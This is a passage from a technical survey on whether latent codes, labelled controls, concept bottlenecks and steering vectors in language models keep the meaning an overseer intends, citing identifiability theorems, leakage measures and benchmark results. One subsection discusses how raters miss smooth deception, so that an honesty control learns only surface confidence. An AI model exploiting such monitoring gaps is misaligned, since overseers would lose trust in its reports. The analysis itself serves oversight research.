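The theorem requires $nk+1$ contexts whose parameters differ in enough independent ways. Two latents with two statistics each need 5 contexts, and sixteen such latents need 33. The number comes from the proof. Suppose two models produce the same data in every context. Take the logarithm of both distributions, and subtract the equation for one context from the equations for the others. Every term that depends on the data alone drops out, which leaves $nk$ linear equations for the $nk$ statistics. Solving them gives

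$$T(z) = A\,\tilde T(\tilde z) + b$$

where $\tilde z$ belongs to the rival model and $A$ is an invertible matrix. The contexts have thus reduced an endless supply of nonlinear rivals to linear mixtures of the statistics. With two or more statistics per latent and some smoothness, Khemakhem and colleagues show that each learned latent depends on exactly one true latent.

The order of the latents and a separate transformation of each one remain undetermined. In general, each transformation can stretch its latent's scale unevenly. In the Gaussian case with changing mean and variance, it can only rescale and shift the latent, because both $z$ and $z^2$ must be at most quadratic in $\tilde z$. If $z$ contained a term in $\tilde z^2$, then $z^2$ would contain one in $\tilde z^4$.

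However, different contexts do not rule out the rotation if they change only the means of Gaussian latents. If complaints were ruder on average but varied just as much in rudeness as other letters, $u$ and $v$ would still be independent in both kinds of letter. A designer with thousands of genre labels may therefore still lack the variation needed to rule out the rotation.

In simulations with five latents and 40 contexts, the identifiable VAE's latents had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. The correlations were much lower for an ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement. An older method, which learned its latents by predicting the context, failed when a single measurement revealed the context, because it could predict well without separating the latents. That could easily happen with text, where "Dear Sir" reveals much about the genre. The identifiable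 VAE, which has to model the data themselves, avoided this failure.

A more serious gap for language models is that the theorem assumes continuous data, while text consists of discrete tokens. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed in the published version that the theorem also covered discrete data, but they later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. Their simulations with discrete data still suggest that recovery is possible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for a decoder that outputs words.

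The latents must also be independent within each context, though they may be correlated overall. For example, if the context is profession, politeness and confidence can be correlated because diplomats are politer and less confident than salespeople. But the condition fails if politer people are also less confident than others in the same profession.

### Pairs, interventions and hidden clusters

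*Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) mentions other kinds of data that can help, namely interventions, counterfactual data and sequences in time, as starting points for methods that recover latent factors.

Paired examples can provide some of this information. Suppose an archive contains pairs of letters that are equally polite but otherwise unrelated, and the designer requires the first dial to have the same value on both. The rotated dial $u$ fails this requirement because it also varies with confidence. But these pairs constrain only the first dial. In the earlier two-bit example, equally polite pairs would confirm the politeness bit, but the second bit could still mix politeness with confidence, so switching from rude to polite would still change confidence. In Shu and colleagues' terms, the first bit is consistent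 with politeness but not restricted to it. The designer would also need pairs matched for confidence.

An intervention sets one quality regardless of the others. An experimenter could give writers the facts for a letter and toss a coin to decide whether each writer should be polite. Politeness then can't depend on the writer's profession or the subject. It may still come with other qualities, because people told to be polite may also start to hedge.

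Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, show that structural assumptions can replace observed contexts. The impossibility theorem allowed any decoder, however strange. Kivva and colleagues assume that the latents come from a mixture of Gaussian clusters and that the decoder is piecewise affine, as a network of ReLU units is. Nobody has to know which text belongs to which cluster, or how many clusters there are. Under a further condition, which excludes decoders that merge too many latent values, they prove two levels of recovery:

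- The data determine the latents up to an affine transformation, which can still mix them.
- If the latents are also independent within each cluster, and between some two clusters each latent's variance changes by a different ratio, only the order, scale and zero point remain open.

The letters satisfy the condition on variances even if nobody has marked which ones are complaints, because the variance of politeness changes by a factor of 4 between the two kinds of letter while the variance of confidence stays the same. With a single cluster, which is the standard VAE prior, the decoder is known only up to a rotation, and the overseer has the original problem again.

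Dropping either assumption makes the model unidentifiable. Kivva and colleagues also warn that the architecture a designer picks may not match the process that produced the data, which isn't necessarily piecewise affine just because the network is. A transformer's token probabilities aren't a piecewise affine function plus noise either. When Kivva and colleagues trained a clustered VAE ten times on handwritten digits, the latents from different runs had an average correlation of about 0.7 by a strict measure and over 0.9 by a looser one. The runs agreed substantially, but not well enough to transfer a label from one to another without checking.

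Collections of text can supply some of this information, with varying reliability:

| Extra information | Where text might supply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts | Genre, author, date, preceding passage | May shift only the averages |
| Pairs that share a quality | Drafts, rewrites, translations | Rewriting usually changes several things |
| Interventions | Texts commissioned for an experiment | Ordinary archives rarely contain them |
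| Hidden clusters | Natural groupings of texts | The decoder must also have the right form |

Contexts are by far the easiest to collect. Pairs are probably more informative for a designer who wants a particular quality, since someone has to choose the quality to make the pair.

### From true factors to a person's concepts

All these results recover the factors that produced the data, which may not be the ones the overseer has words for. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) distinguishes the factors that cause an observation from the concepts a particular person uses to describe it. For example, biological processes in the tree make an apple ripe, but a shopper judges ripeness by how red the apple is. A model could recover those processes perfectly and still have no variable the shopper understands.

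They describe interpretability as the transfer of names. Imagine that a person has a knob for each of their own concepts and a display of the machine's variables. The person turns the politeness knob and watches the display. If one variable responds in a way they can follow, they can call it "politeness" too. Write $H$ for the person's concepts and $M$ for the machine's variables. The two are aligned if each named variable has the form

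$$M_j = \mu_j(H_{\pi(j)}, N_j)$$

where $\pi(j)$ picks out one concept, $N_j$ is independent noise, and two conditions hold:

1. While the chosen concept stays fixed, changes to the others leave $M_j$ alone.
2. As the concept increases, the average value of $M_j$ moves in one direction only.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, so the second makes alignment stricter than disentanglement. Suppose a variable encodes politeness on a scale from 0 to 10 but in shuffled order, so that 3 stands for a courteous letter, 4 for an insult and 5 for a neutral note. The variable depends only on politeness, so it is perfectly disentangled, but an overseer who increases it can't tell whether the text will become more or less polite.

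Concepts can also depend on each other. People expect heated metal to change colour, and would not call a variable "temperature" if it had no such effect. This complicates the demand that a control should change little besides the intended concept. If an overseer thinks tact requires some hedging, a tact control should add hedges, but it should not change the subject.

The account is explicitly about particular people. Marconato and colleagues point out that a doctor needs the concept "intraepithelial", which a patient may find gibberish. A familiar word in labels from an online collection or a language model may not mean what the overseer takes it to mean.

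It also concerns mainly one direction. The person changes their own variables and watches the machine's, whereas the overseer of a latent control sets the machine's variable and looks at the text. Marconato and colleagues give an example in which the machine's variables respond correctly in the first case but not in the second. A machine has well-aligned variables for temperature and colour, but in its own causal model temperature has no effect on colour. The variables describe heated metal correctly, but setting the temperature variable by hand doesn't change the colour variable.

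### Concept leakage

If people label which texts are polite, training can make a variable match those labels. The variable can still carry other information, a fault known as concept leakage.

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) describes an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, who used labelled images to train one variable to recognise the digit 4 and another to recognise the digit 5. They then showed the model other digits. A classifier given only those two variables could tell whether the digit was odd or even significantly better than by guessing. Presumably the variable for 4 responds a little differently to a 9 than to an 8, and the classifier uses such differences.

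More labels for 4 and 5 don't solve this. According to *GlanceNets*, if the labelled factors are correlated with unlabelled ones, a variable that matches the labelled factors more closely also carries more information about the unlabelled ones. The paper's model is designed to detect inputs unlike its training data and leave them unclassified. This helps with classification, but an overseer often wants a control specifically for unusual inputs.

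Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by how much the variables $M$ help to predict something they shouldn't reveal, $Y$:

$$\Lambda = \max_{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Y \mid M)\big] - \max_{r}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log r(Y)\big]$$

The first predictor takes $M$ as input and the second doesn't. The test data have to vary the unrelated factors independently, because otherwise a harmless correlation would count as leakage.

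In Hu and Li's training data, most restaurant reviews were positive and most others were negative, so a sentiment variable trained on them may also encode whether a review is about a restaurant. This leakage can be measured on a balanced set, in which half the reviews of each sentiment are about restaurants. If a classifier can use the variable to identify the category 80 per cent of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, the leakage is about 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. Checking only whether the variable predicts sentiment could miss this. If the decoder uses the extra information, changing the sentiment also changes the subject, as it did in Hu and Li's models.

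### How many labels do the names require?

If a model has already separated the right factors, a person only needs to find out which factor each variable represents and how its scale works. Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching $\ell$ yes-or-no concepts can take up to $2^\ell$ labelled examples without alignment, while with alignment the number grows in proportion to $\ell$. For 20 concepts, that means up to about a million examples without alignment and a few dozen with it.

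Fokkema and colleagues turn this into a procedure with a guarantee. They assume that an earlier method has recovered the causal factors up to order and a separate transformation of each, and that the person's concepts correspond to the same factors. Then they take a modest set of examples labelled for every concept and proceed as follows:

1. For each concept, fit a regression that predicts its labels from all the machine's variables at once. A penalty called the group lasso pushes the whole contribution of an unhelpful variable to zero.
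2. Note how strongly each variable contributes to each concept.
3. Choose the one-to-one matching with the largest total contribution.

To estimate the contributions to within $E$, with probability of failure at most $\delta$ across all $d$ concepts, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{64\,c^2\sigma^2\Big(p + \sqrt{8p\log(d/\delta)} + 8\log(d/\delta)\Big)}{E^2}$$

examples, where $\sigma$ is the noise in the labels, $p$ the number of features the regression uses per variable, and $c$ a constant that depends on how correlated the variables are. The number of concepts appears only inside a logarithm. With $p = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, going from 10 concepts to 1,000 requires only about 1.8 times as many labels. The guarantee has a demanding condition, though. In the simplest case no two variables may have a correlation above about 0.07. Politeness and formality surely exceed that, although the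 method also worked in simulations with much higher correlations.

Fokkema and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated time series and on images of three-dimensional objects. The table gives the percentage of variables that the linear version matched to the wrong concept. The DMS-VAE model uses the structure of such time series.

| Labelled examples | DMS-VAE, time series | Identifiable VAE, time series | Identifiable VAE, images |
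|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 56% | 45% |
| 20 | 0% | 41% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A hundred labels or fewer were often enough to name every variable correctly, but a correct name didn't guarantee that the variable captured the concept well. With 10,000 labels, the identifiable VAE's matched variables explained only 28 per cent of the variance of the true factors in the time series, compared with 77 per cent for DMS-VAE. Adding labels can't recover what the earlier method failed to separate. This shortfall would be harder to notice in ordinary prose.

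### Labelling the control directly

A designer can supply the control's value during training instead of recovering hidden factors. The variable is then not strictly latent, because the training data include it. Samuel, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tried this in *CIE* with a single attribute, the number of words in an answer.

They fine-tuned chat models to receive an extra vector alongside the instruction. The model learns two endpoints, one for the shortest answers and one for the longest, and a request for $w$ words corresponds to a point between them:

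$$e(w) = e_{\text{low}} + \frac{w - w_{\min}}{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}\,\big(e_{\text{high}} - e_{\text{low}}\big)$$

In training, $w$ is the actual length of the answer in the data, so a program can produce every label by counting words. All settings share the same two endpoints, so the model also learns something about 80-word answers from a 60-word example, which it would not do if each length had a separate code.

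To test the control, Samuel and colleagues gave each instruction ten target lengths, from 20 to 200 words. For comparison, they asked the original models in plain words for an exact number of words. These are the percentages of answers within 10 per cent of the target:

| Model | Request in the prompt | Trained control |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 39.0 | 71.7 |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 9.9 | 68.4 |
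| Qwen 1.5 (7 billion) | 14.8 | 62.7 |

The control also beat Ruler, a method with a separate token for each length category, by about 7 to 16 percentage points on a test that allowed an error of ten words. On a data set unlike the training data, Llama and Gemma kept most of their accuracy, but Qwen's fell to 38.5 per cent. In the test with ten targets, answers matched the target length exactly only around 5 per cent of the time or less. GPT-4 rated the controlled answers as good as or better than the prompted ones more often than it rated them worse, so the control did not obviously damage the writing.

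This is good evidence that a labelled control can carry a simple intention. One setting has the same meaning on every instruction, and anyone can check the result. The models date from early 2024, so the gap to prompting may have narrowed. Botcazou, Amghar and colleagues, in *Progress Ratio Embeddings*, found that another length control, a countdown of the remaining tokens, became unstable when the requested length was outside the training range. They replaced it with a continuous signal of how much of the text is complete. Even for length, then, how the label is encoded affects whether its meaning extends to new values.

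### Concept-bottleneck language models

A concept bottleneck routes a model's computation through variables that people have named and labelled. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) provides a recent test that is instructive for an overseer. In its model, an encoder turns a review into a code with a separate block of 32 numbers for each attribute. A small classifier predicts each attribute from its block, and training adjusts the blocks until the predictions are correct. The code then modifies the layers of a language model that writes the review.

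At the time of use there is no review to encode, so someone has to produce a code for, say, a negative review of a Mexican restaurant in the past tense. Bing and Shao compared two main ways to do this:

- Classifier inversion starts from a rough code and adjusts it until the classifiers report the requested attributes.
- A label prior is a small network that maps the requested attributes to the average code of training reviews that have them.

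Their main data set labels reviews with sentiment, the writer's gender, cuisine and tense. Cuisine has five possible values and the others have two each, so choosing at random gets 42.5 per cent of attributes right on average. An independent classifier judged the generated reviews. The inversion figures come from 39 combinations of attributes that appeared in training, while the label prior figures come from one combination that did not appear in training.

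| Language model | Classifier inversion | Label prior |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 43.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 46.9% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 41.5% | 76.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 45.3% | 64.2% |

With inversion, the model's own classifiers classified the code as exactly what the user had asked for, but the generated text matched the request no better than chance. Much of it was repeated words or had nothing to do with restaurants. An overseer who relied on a display of the concept values would not have noticed the problem.

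Bing and Shao traced the failure to codes unlike any in training. By a standard measure of distance, the inverted codes were 3.3 to 3.7 units from the centre of the training codes, compared with about 1 for the code of a real review and 0.5 to 0.6 for the label prior. In the Llama model, the inverted codes changed the activations about 40 times as much as a real review's code did. When a penalty kept the codes closer to those in training, accuracy rose to 57.4 per cent for the smallest GPT-2 and 52.8 per cent for Llama. This supports the explanation, though every version of inversion still did worse than the label prior.

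The label prior's success is limited. It averaged 76 per cent per attribute, so if errors are independent and equally common, all four attributes are right in only about a third of reviews. Withholding one combination is also a narrow test, although the label prior again did better when the researchers withheld half of the 40 combinations.

These results also contain slight evidence of leakage. Codes for reviews with identical labels differed more from one another than the average codes for different label combinations did. Bing and Shao regard this variation as noise from individual sentences, which the label prior averages out. But a code that varies with the sentence may also give the decoder information about wording or subject, beyond the four attributes it is named for.

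Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) apply the bottleneck on a far larger scale in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. An automatic annotator then labelled over a trillion tokens of text, and the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to predict the concepts along with the text.

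The concept module sits just before the model's final step. That step is linear, and the vector it uses to predict a token is a sum of contributions, so each token's score splits exactly into one part per contribution. A user can see how much a concept contributed to a word, and can amplify or suppress that concept. No list of concepts covers everything in a text, so an "unknown" channel learns the rest without labels.

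The module makes up only 4 per cent of the parameters, and Steerling-8B's benchmark scores are on average within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments across a thousandfold range of computation, larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and separated the known concepts from the unknown channel more cleanly.

This separation is directly relevant to leakage, and the trend is encouraging. But it concerns only the boundary between named and unnamed information, so two named concepts, such as "formal" and "legal", could still share information even if neither shares any with the unknown channel. Similarly, the exact accounting gives the contribution of the variable called "formal", but whether that variable means what the overseer means by "formal" depends on the tags and the annotator.

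### Which intentions can a label record?

A label can depend only on what the labeller observed. Length is easy to label because a program can count the words, and that count is what length means here. Tense and language are nearly as easy to label.

Labels also suit tone, though tone is less exact. Politeness depends largely on how a text strikes its readers, so their judgements measure it fairly directly. Samuel and colleagues note that extending their method to politeness or sarcasm would require a meaningful scale for something fairly subjective. The choice of raters also matters, because a control trained on average ratings reflects the average rater's idea of politeness, which may be wrong for an overseer whose readers have different standards. A few hundred labels from such readers might correct this.

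Honesty is much harder because it depends on the relation between a text and what its writer believed. Two witnesses can sign the same statement, one believing it and the other lying. Someone who sees only the statement must give both the same label, so labels of this kind would not separate the honest witness from the lying one, however many were collected.

The errors are also systematic. Suppose raters read 1,000 answers, of which 200 are deceptive. They catch the 120 clumsy ones, miss the 80 smooth ones, and wrongly mark 80 honest but hesitant answers as deceptive. Of the 800 answers they label honest, a tenth are then deceptive and few admit doubt. A control trained on these labels would partly control how sure the model sounds. It would also score well in any test that used the same raters.

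Harmlessness depends on things outside the text too. A list of cleaning products that give off toxic fumes when mixed protects one reader and helps another hurt someone. Labellers can reliably mark slurs and explicit threats, so a control over those is feasible, but it would control offensive wording rather than harmlessness.

An intervention could supply a better label for honesty than a rater's impression of the text. An experimenter could tell each writer a fact and toss a coin to decide whether the writer should report it or mislead the reader about it. The label would then record what the writer was trying to do. A control trained on such texts might still learn only how people lie when an experimenter asks them to.

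## Does a latent code keep its meaning from one input to the next?

A latent code can have the meaning an overseer intends on the texts where someone checked it and a different meaning on other texts. Altabaa and Lafferty built a method and a benchmark to test whether a code that selects a certain problem-solving strategy on one problem selects the same strategy on the next.

### Splitting a trained model into a router and a generator

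They start with a base model that already solves problems in several ways. Let $x$ be a problem, $y$ a written solution, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ the base model's distribution over solutions. The aim is to rewrite that distribution as

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) \approx \int r(z \mid x)\, g(y \mid x, z)\, dz$$

The router $r$ reads the problem $x$ and outputs a distribution over $z$, a vector of 64 numbers in the main experiments. A program samples $z$ from this distribution and inserts it as one extra token, which the generator $g$ attends to while writing the solution $y$. An overseer could skip the router and set $z$ by hand. The router and generator are a single copy of the base model with small adapters. A second adapted copy, the posterior $q(z \mid x, y)$, infers $z$ from both the problem and the solution, and is used only during training.

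All the training solutions come from the base model itself, which makes posterior collapse especially hard to avoid. A decoder trained from scratch predicts badly at first, so $z$ can help it for a while. This generator starts as a copy of the model that wrote the solutions, so it already predicts them as well as anything can without $z$. Written as a loss, the usual objective is

$$-\log p_\phi(y \mid x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,p_\phi(z \mid x, y)\big)$$

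where $p_\phi$ is the router and generator combined. If the generator ignores $z$, then $p_\phi(y \mid x)$ equals $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the first term is on average as low as it can be. The exact posterior then equals the router's distribution, so $q$ can match it and the second term is zero. The model therefore starts training very close to an optimum in which $z$ does nothing. When Altabaa and Lafferty trained with this objective, the solutions stayed valid, the KL divergence between posterior and router collapsed, and $z$ had little to do with strategy.

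### Putting the weight where a choice shows

Their own objective is

$$\frac{1}{c_\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \big(-\log g(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})\big)\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,r(z \mid x)\big)$$

The logarithm is the generator's loss on token $t$, and $a_t$ is that token's weight. The constant $c_\theta$ is the base model's average loss per token. Dividing by it turns the first term into the fraction of the base model's loss that remains when the generator is given $z$, so the term is 1 on average if $z$ doesn't reduce the loss. $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

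The weights depend on the base model's surprisal, $b_t = -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which is high for tokens that the base model considered unlikely:

$$a_t = \frac{\alpha}{T} + (1-\alpha)\,w_t, \qquad w_t \propto b_t^{\gamma}$$

$\alpha$ sets the fraction of the weight spread equally across all tokens, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the rest concentrates on surprising tokens. The weights $w_t$ are rescaled to keep the base model's total weighted loss on each solution unchanged.

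Strategies should appear at surprising tokens. Take adding up the list 3, 7, 2, 8. Working from left to right gives 3+7=10, then 10+2=12, then 12+8=20. Working in pairs gives 3+7=10, then 2+8=10, then 10+10=20. Working from right to left presumably starts with the 8. If the base model uses the three methods equally often, the opening 3 of a solution in pairs has a probability of 2/3, or a surprisal of 0.41 nats. After the first sum, the 2 that begins the second pair has a probability of 1/2, or 0.69 nats. Nearly everything else is arithmetic, which the model can predict.

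Suppose the solution has ten other tokens with a surprisal of 0.02 nats each. The two choices then account for 85 per cent of the base model's loss if the tokens are weighted equally, and 99 per cent if the weights are proportional to surprisal.

If $z$ encodes the method, it removes that share of the loss but adds a KL divergence of 1.10 nats, the information in a choice among three methods. The KL penalty exceeds the saving at $\beta = 1$ but is only 0.11 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. Altabaa and Lafferty likewise found that their objectives worked once $\beta$ was small enough. By the same arithmetic, the ordinary objective should also have worked with a small $\beta$, but it did poorly at every value they tried, down to 0.01. The result therefore probably depends on the collapsed starting point as well as on where the optimum lies.

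### Six kinds of problem, three methods for each

The benchmark consists of problems that a program can both solve and grade:

| Family | Methods |
|---|---|
| Adding four single digits | Left to right; right to left; in pairs |
| Sorting five digits | Bubble sort; insertion sort; merge sort |
| Finding a shortest path on a grid | Right first; down first; alternating |
| Solving a linear equation | Subtract then divide; divide then subtract; inverse operations |
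| Converting a number to another base | Repeated division; via binary; decomposition |
| Adding two three-digit numbers | Carrying from the right; partial sums from the left; rounding |

Altabaa and Lafferty first trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on solutions that used the three methods equally often. They then froze each model and split it, using one router and generator for all six families. The training did not use the names of the methods. A parser labeled the method in each finished solution, and the researchers used these labels only for evaluation.

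The two main measures are distributional fidelity and analogical consistency. Distributional fidelity is the share of generated solutions that are valid and follow a recognised method. Analogical consistency is how often two solutions use the same method when a $z$ drawn for one problem is reused on another from the same family. A generator that ignored $z$ and kept the original mix of methods would score one third on analogical consistency.

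A model that sorted every list by bubble sort would score perfectly on both measures, although its control would be useless. That probably didn't happen here, because the generator had to reconstruct solutions of all three kinds during training, but a direct count of the methods in its output would be better evidence.

Altabaa and Lafferty compared the training objectives using the best value of $\beta$ for each. The ordinary objective kept the solutions valid but left $z$ poorly aligned with the methods. The new objective and its variants also kept the solutions valid, and they aligned $z$ with the methods much better.

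The most informative comparison uses inverse weights, so that the tokens the base model already predicts well count most. This weakened the alignment. In the example of the four digits, inverse weights would cut the two choices' share of the loss from 85 to 17 per cent, so encoding the method would reduce the loss by much less. Inverse weights are also uneven, so uneven weights alone don't explain the improvement.

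Two further results fit this explanation. Across all the training methods, runs with a lower surprisal-weighted loss tended to have better alignment. When the loss was weighted by surprisal alone, the generator got somewhat worse on routine tokens, apparently because they received too little weight, so Altabaa and Lafferty recommend keeping some equal weighting across tokens.

They also found that a simple linear classifier could often read the method from the base model's internal activations before they added any latent variable. This kind of evidence needs to be interpreted with care. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examined two models that reason in continuous vectors instead of words. Patterns that earlier work had taken as signs of a reasoning mechanism also appeared in control models without it, and they didn't always affect behaviour. Analogical consistency is stronger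 evidence because the experimenter sets $z$ and observes what the model writes.

### One code, several strategies

The same latent region can stand for different methods in different families. When Altabaa and Lafferty pooled all 18 methods, a linear classifier could separate them from $z$ only if it was also given the family. For example, a region that stands for merge sort on a list of digits might stand for "down first" on a grid.

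The headline score doesn't show whether a code's meaning changes between families of problems, because both problems in each test come from the same family. An overseer who found the code for a careful method on one kind of problem and used it everywhere could get an unrelated method on another kind. The film-review bit that produced positive reviews of comedies and negative reviews of horror films has the same fault.

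This happens because the generator can identify the family from the problem, so $z$ only has to specify which of three methods to use. Reusing three regions for all six families works as well as having 18 separate ones. Most methods also have no shared meaning across families. Bubble sort, for example, has no counterpart on a grid. But some methods are similar across families, such as adding a list from left to right and adding two numbers by partial sums from the left, and nothing in the objective rewards giving them the same code.

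An overseer could work around this by keeping a separate list of meanings for each family. That is feasible for six families with clear borders, but ordinary requests are harder to sort. For example, a request to rank some prices and then add up the three lowest belongs to two families.

### What the recovery theorem requires

Altabaa and Lafferty also ask when training is guaranteed to find the intended strategies. They call recovery weak if $z$ identifies the strategy on each problem but the same value of $z$ may stand for different strategies on different problems. Strong recovery requires each value to stand for the same strategy on every problem.

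Three strategies can be numbered in six ways. For ten problems there are $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, combinations of numberings, and only six use the same numbering for every problem. $z$ carries exactly the same information about the solution in every combination, so an objective that rewards only information can't favor a consistent code.

Their theorem adds a preference for simplicity. For an encoder $q$, let $I_q$ be the information that $z$ carries about the solution beyond what the problem reveals. Let $A(q)$ be the lowest cost of a router and generator to go with that encoder, counting both their errors and a penalty for complexity. If $\beta < 1$, minimising the loss is the same as maximising the score

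$$J(q) = I_q(Y; Z \mid X) - \frac{A(q)}{1-\beta}$$

Let $q^\star$ be an encoder that always reports the true strategy $S^\star$, and let $d(q, S^\star)$ measure how far $z$ and the strategy are from determining each other. The margin is

$$\Delta(\delta) = J(q^\star) - \sup_{q:\; d(q, S^\star) \ge \delta} J(q)$$

If the margin is positive, every encoder that minimises the loss lies within distance $\delta$ of the true strategy. Every encoder at distance $\delta$ or more scores lower than $q^\star$, and a minimiser has the highest possible score, so no encoder that far away can be a minimiser.

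The hard part is showing that the margin is positive. Suppose a rival encoder ignores strategy and records which of eight equally common lengths the solution has. Its code carries 2.08 nats of information, compared with 1.10 for a choice among three strategies. With $\beta = 0.1$, the true strategy scores better only if the penalty for the rival's router and generator is at least 0.88 nats larger. The length encoder scores better if the networks can fit both encoders perfectly and complexity is not penalized.

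Altabaa and Lafferty call their theory preliminary. The theorem assumes that the strategy can be inferred from the finished solution, that $q^\star$ is among the available encoders, and that training reaches the minimum. The complexity penalty represents whatever biases networks towards simple solutions, and Altabaa and Lafferty don't measure it for their models. As the penalty shrinks, the router and generator can reproduce the base model more exactly, but the objective increasingly favours whichever encoder carries the most information, even if that information is superficial. The theorem also leaves out the surprisal weights, so it can't explain why they helped.

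Simplicity may still explain the pattern in the experiments. Within one family, a single rule such as "this region means working in pairs" covers every list, and it should be easier for a network to learn than a separate rule for each list. A rule shared by sorting and grid paths would simplify learning much less.

### The same problem in video models

Most other recent tests that reuse a code on new inputs come from video and robotics. Many of them use the latent-action design that Jia and colleagues adapted to text, in which an encoder infers $z$ from two successive frames and a decoder predicts the second frame from the first and $z$. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Olaf-World* that such a model can use a different code for the same action in every context without changing its prediction loss. If the encoder outputs $G_c(z)$ instead of $z$, where $G_c$ is any reversible map chosen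 for context $c$, and the decoder undoes the map, every prediction stays the same. For example, "move forward" can have one code in a street and another in a forest. The KL penalty with a standard VAE encoder excludes most of these maps, but a model can still swap coordinates or flip their signs from one context to another.

The remedy uses a frozen, separately trained video encoder to summarise each frame. The direction in which this summary changes over a clip represents what happened, and an extra loss term aligns the clip's average latent action with that direction. Similar changes should therefore get similar codes in different scenes.

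Jiang and colleagues tested this on first-person and third-person game videos with eight known actions. They trained a linear classifier to predict the action from $z$ in one view and tested it in both. The scores below are averaged over the actions and range from 0 to 1. AdaWorld is an earlier model without the alignment term.

| Classifier trained on → tested on | AdaWorld | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
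| First person → first person | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| First person → third person | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Third person → third person | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Third person → first person | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Alignment helped in every case, but the scores still fell by about a quarter when the view changed. Whoever picks the reference encoder in effect decides which events count as the same, and that choice also affected the scores a great deal. In a shorter training run, two encoders trained on video gave first-person scores of 0.70 and 0.66, while one trained on still images gave 0.23.

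Jiang and colleagues also applied the latent actions from one clip to a different scene. This often worked, but not always. When a transferred path would have led to a collision, the model sometimes removed or altered the obstacle. When the original clip showed a new character arriving, the model moved the camera instead of adding a character.

*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) describes a similar test with everyday videos, which applies the latent action of a person entering a room to a scene that already has someone in it. The entrance transferred adequately, but with higher-capacity latents the person already there either moved with the newcomer or vanished. *CLAW* (2026) also reports that latents from one recording produced corresponding behaviour in a different visual setting.

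Counting how often a code recurs is weaker evidence, because a code can recur with different meanings, as the codes in Altabaa and Lafferty's benchmark do across families. In *CoBoVLA* (2026), a robot model with discrete action codes, half of the main codes appear in at least seven of ten tasks, possibly because the tasks share movements such as reaching and grasping.

A code can also transfer successfully and still carry information about its source. *Action Transfer Across Character Body Plans in Latent-Action World Models* (2026) discusses an earlier system called SCAR, whose training penalised codes that revealed which robot was moving. Transfer between two robots improved, yet a classifier could still identify the robot from the codes with 100 per cent accuracy. This is concept leakage again, and the decoder could use the leaked information to treat the same movement differently depending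 on which robot the code came from.

### How far do arithmetic problems resemble open text?

Altabaa and Lafferty's experiment is good evidence that an unlabelled latent variable in a pretrained language model can keep one meaning across problems of the same kind. They leave open whether the method extends to open-ended reasoning, where there are strong reasons to expect more trouble.

In the benchmark, the problem and the method together determine the whole solution. If the base model has learned the task well, it is uncertain about almost nothing except the method. No latent variable can then carry much more than 1.10 nats about the solution, so a rival based on length or wording can't carry much more information than one based on method. The benchmark therefore excludes the case in which the theorem predicts failure.

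Ordinary text is very different. If a model's uncertainty averaged 2.5 bits per token, a 100-token passage would contain 250 bits, and a choice among three strategies would make up 1.6 bits, or about 0.6 per cent of the total. Most of the surprising tokens would be names, details and choices between synonyms, and the surprisal weights would direct $z$ towards those as well as towards the strategy. A strategy may also be rare in a real model's output, whereas here each one accounted for a third of the training solutions.

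Measuring success would be harder too. No parser can identify the strategy of an essay or a piece of advice. Even for mathematics, *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* found that common measures of diversity mostly pick up surface variation rather than differences in how a model solves a problem. It instead uses a language model, calibrated against human judgements, to assess the approach. Someone who tested a latent control with one of the common measures could mistake a change of phrasing for a change of strategy.

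Supplying the strategy during training can make $z$ less dependent on wording. *Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs* (2025) does this for tasks such as syllogisms and mathematical derivations. Its encoder averages the codes of several examples that use the same rule, which should cancel much of what is peculiar to each example. But someone first has to sort the examples by rule, which for open-ended text is much of the work an unsupervised latent variable was meant to avoid.

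## Does activation steering carry a chosen meaning more reliably?

Activation steering also starts from examples that someone has sorted, but it doesn't change the model's weights. An overseer collects pairs of texts that differ in the desired quality, and a program uses the pairs to compute a vector to add to the model's activations.

### How to make a steering vector

The most common recipe is contrastive activation addition. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with 32 layers. One of the target behaviours was a preference for immediate rewards. A question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, as answers A and B. A program then does the following:

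1. It appends the impatient answer to one copy of the question and the patient answer to another.
2. It runs the model on both copies and records the activations after layer 13 at the answer letter, which are 4,096 numbers each time.
3. It subtracts the patient activations from the impatient ones.
4. It repeats this for 250 questions and averages the differences.

If $h(x_i^+)$ and $h(x_i^-)$ are the activations for the two copies of question $i$, the steering vector is

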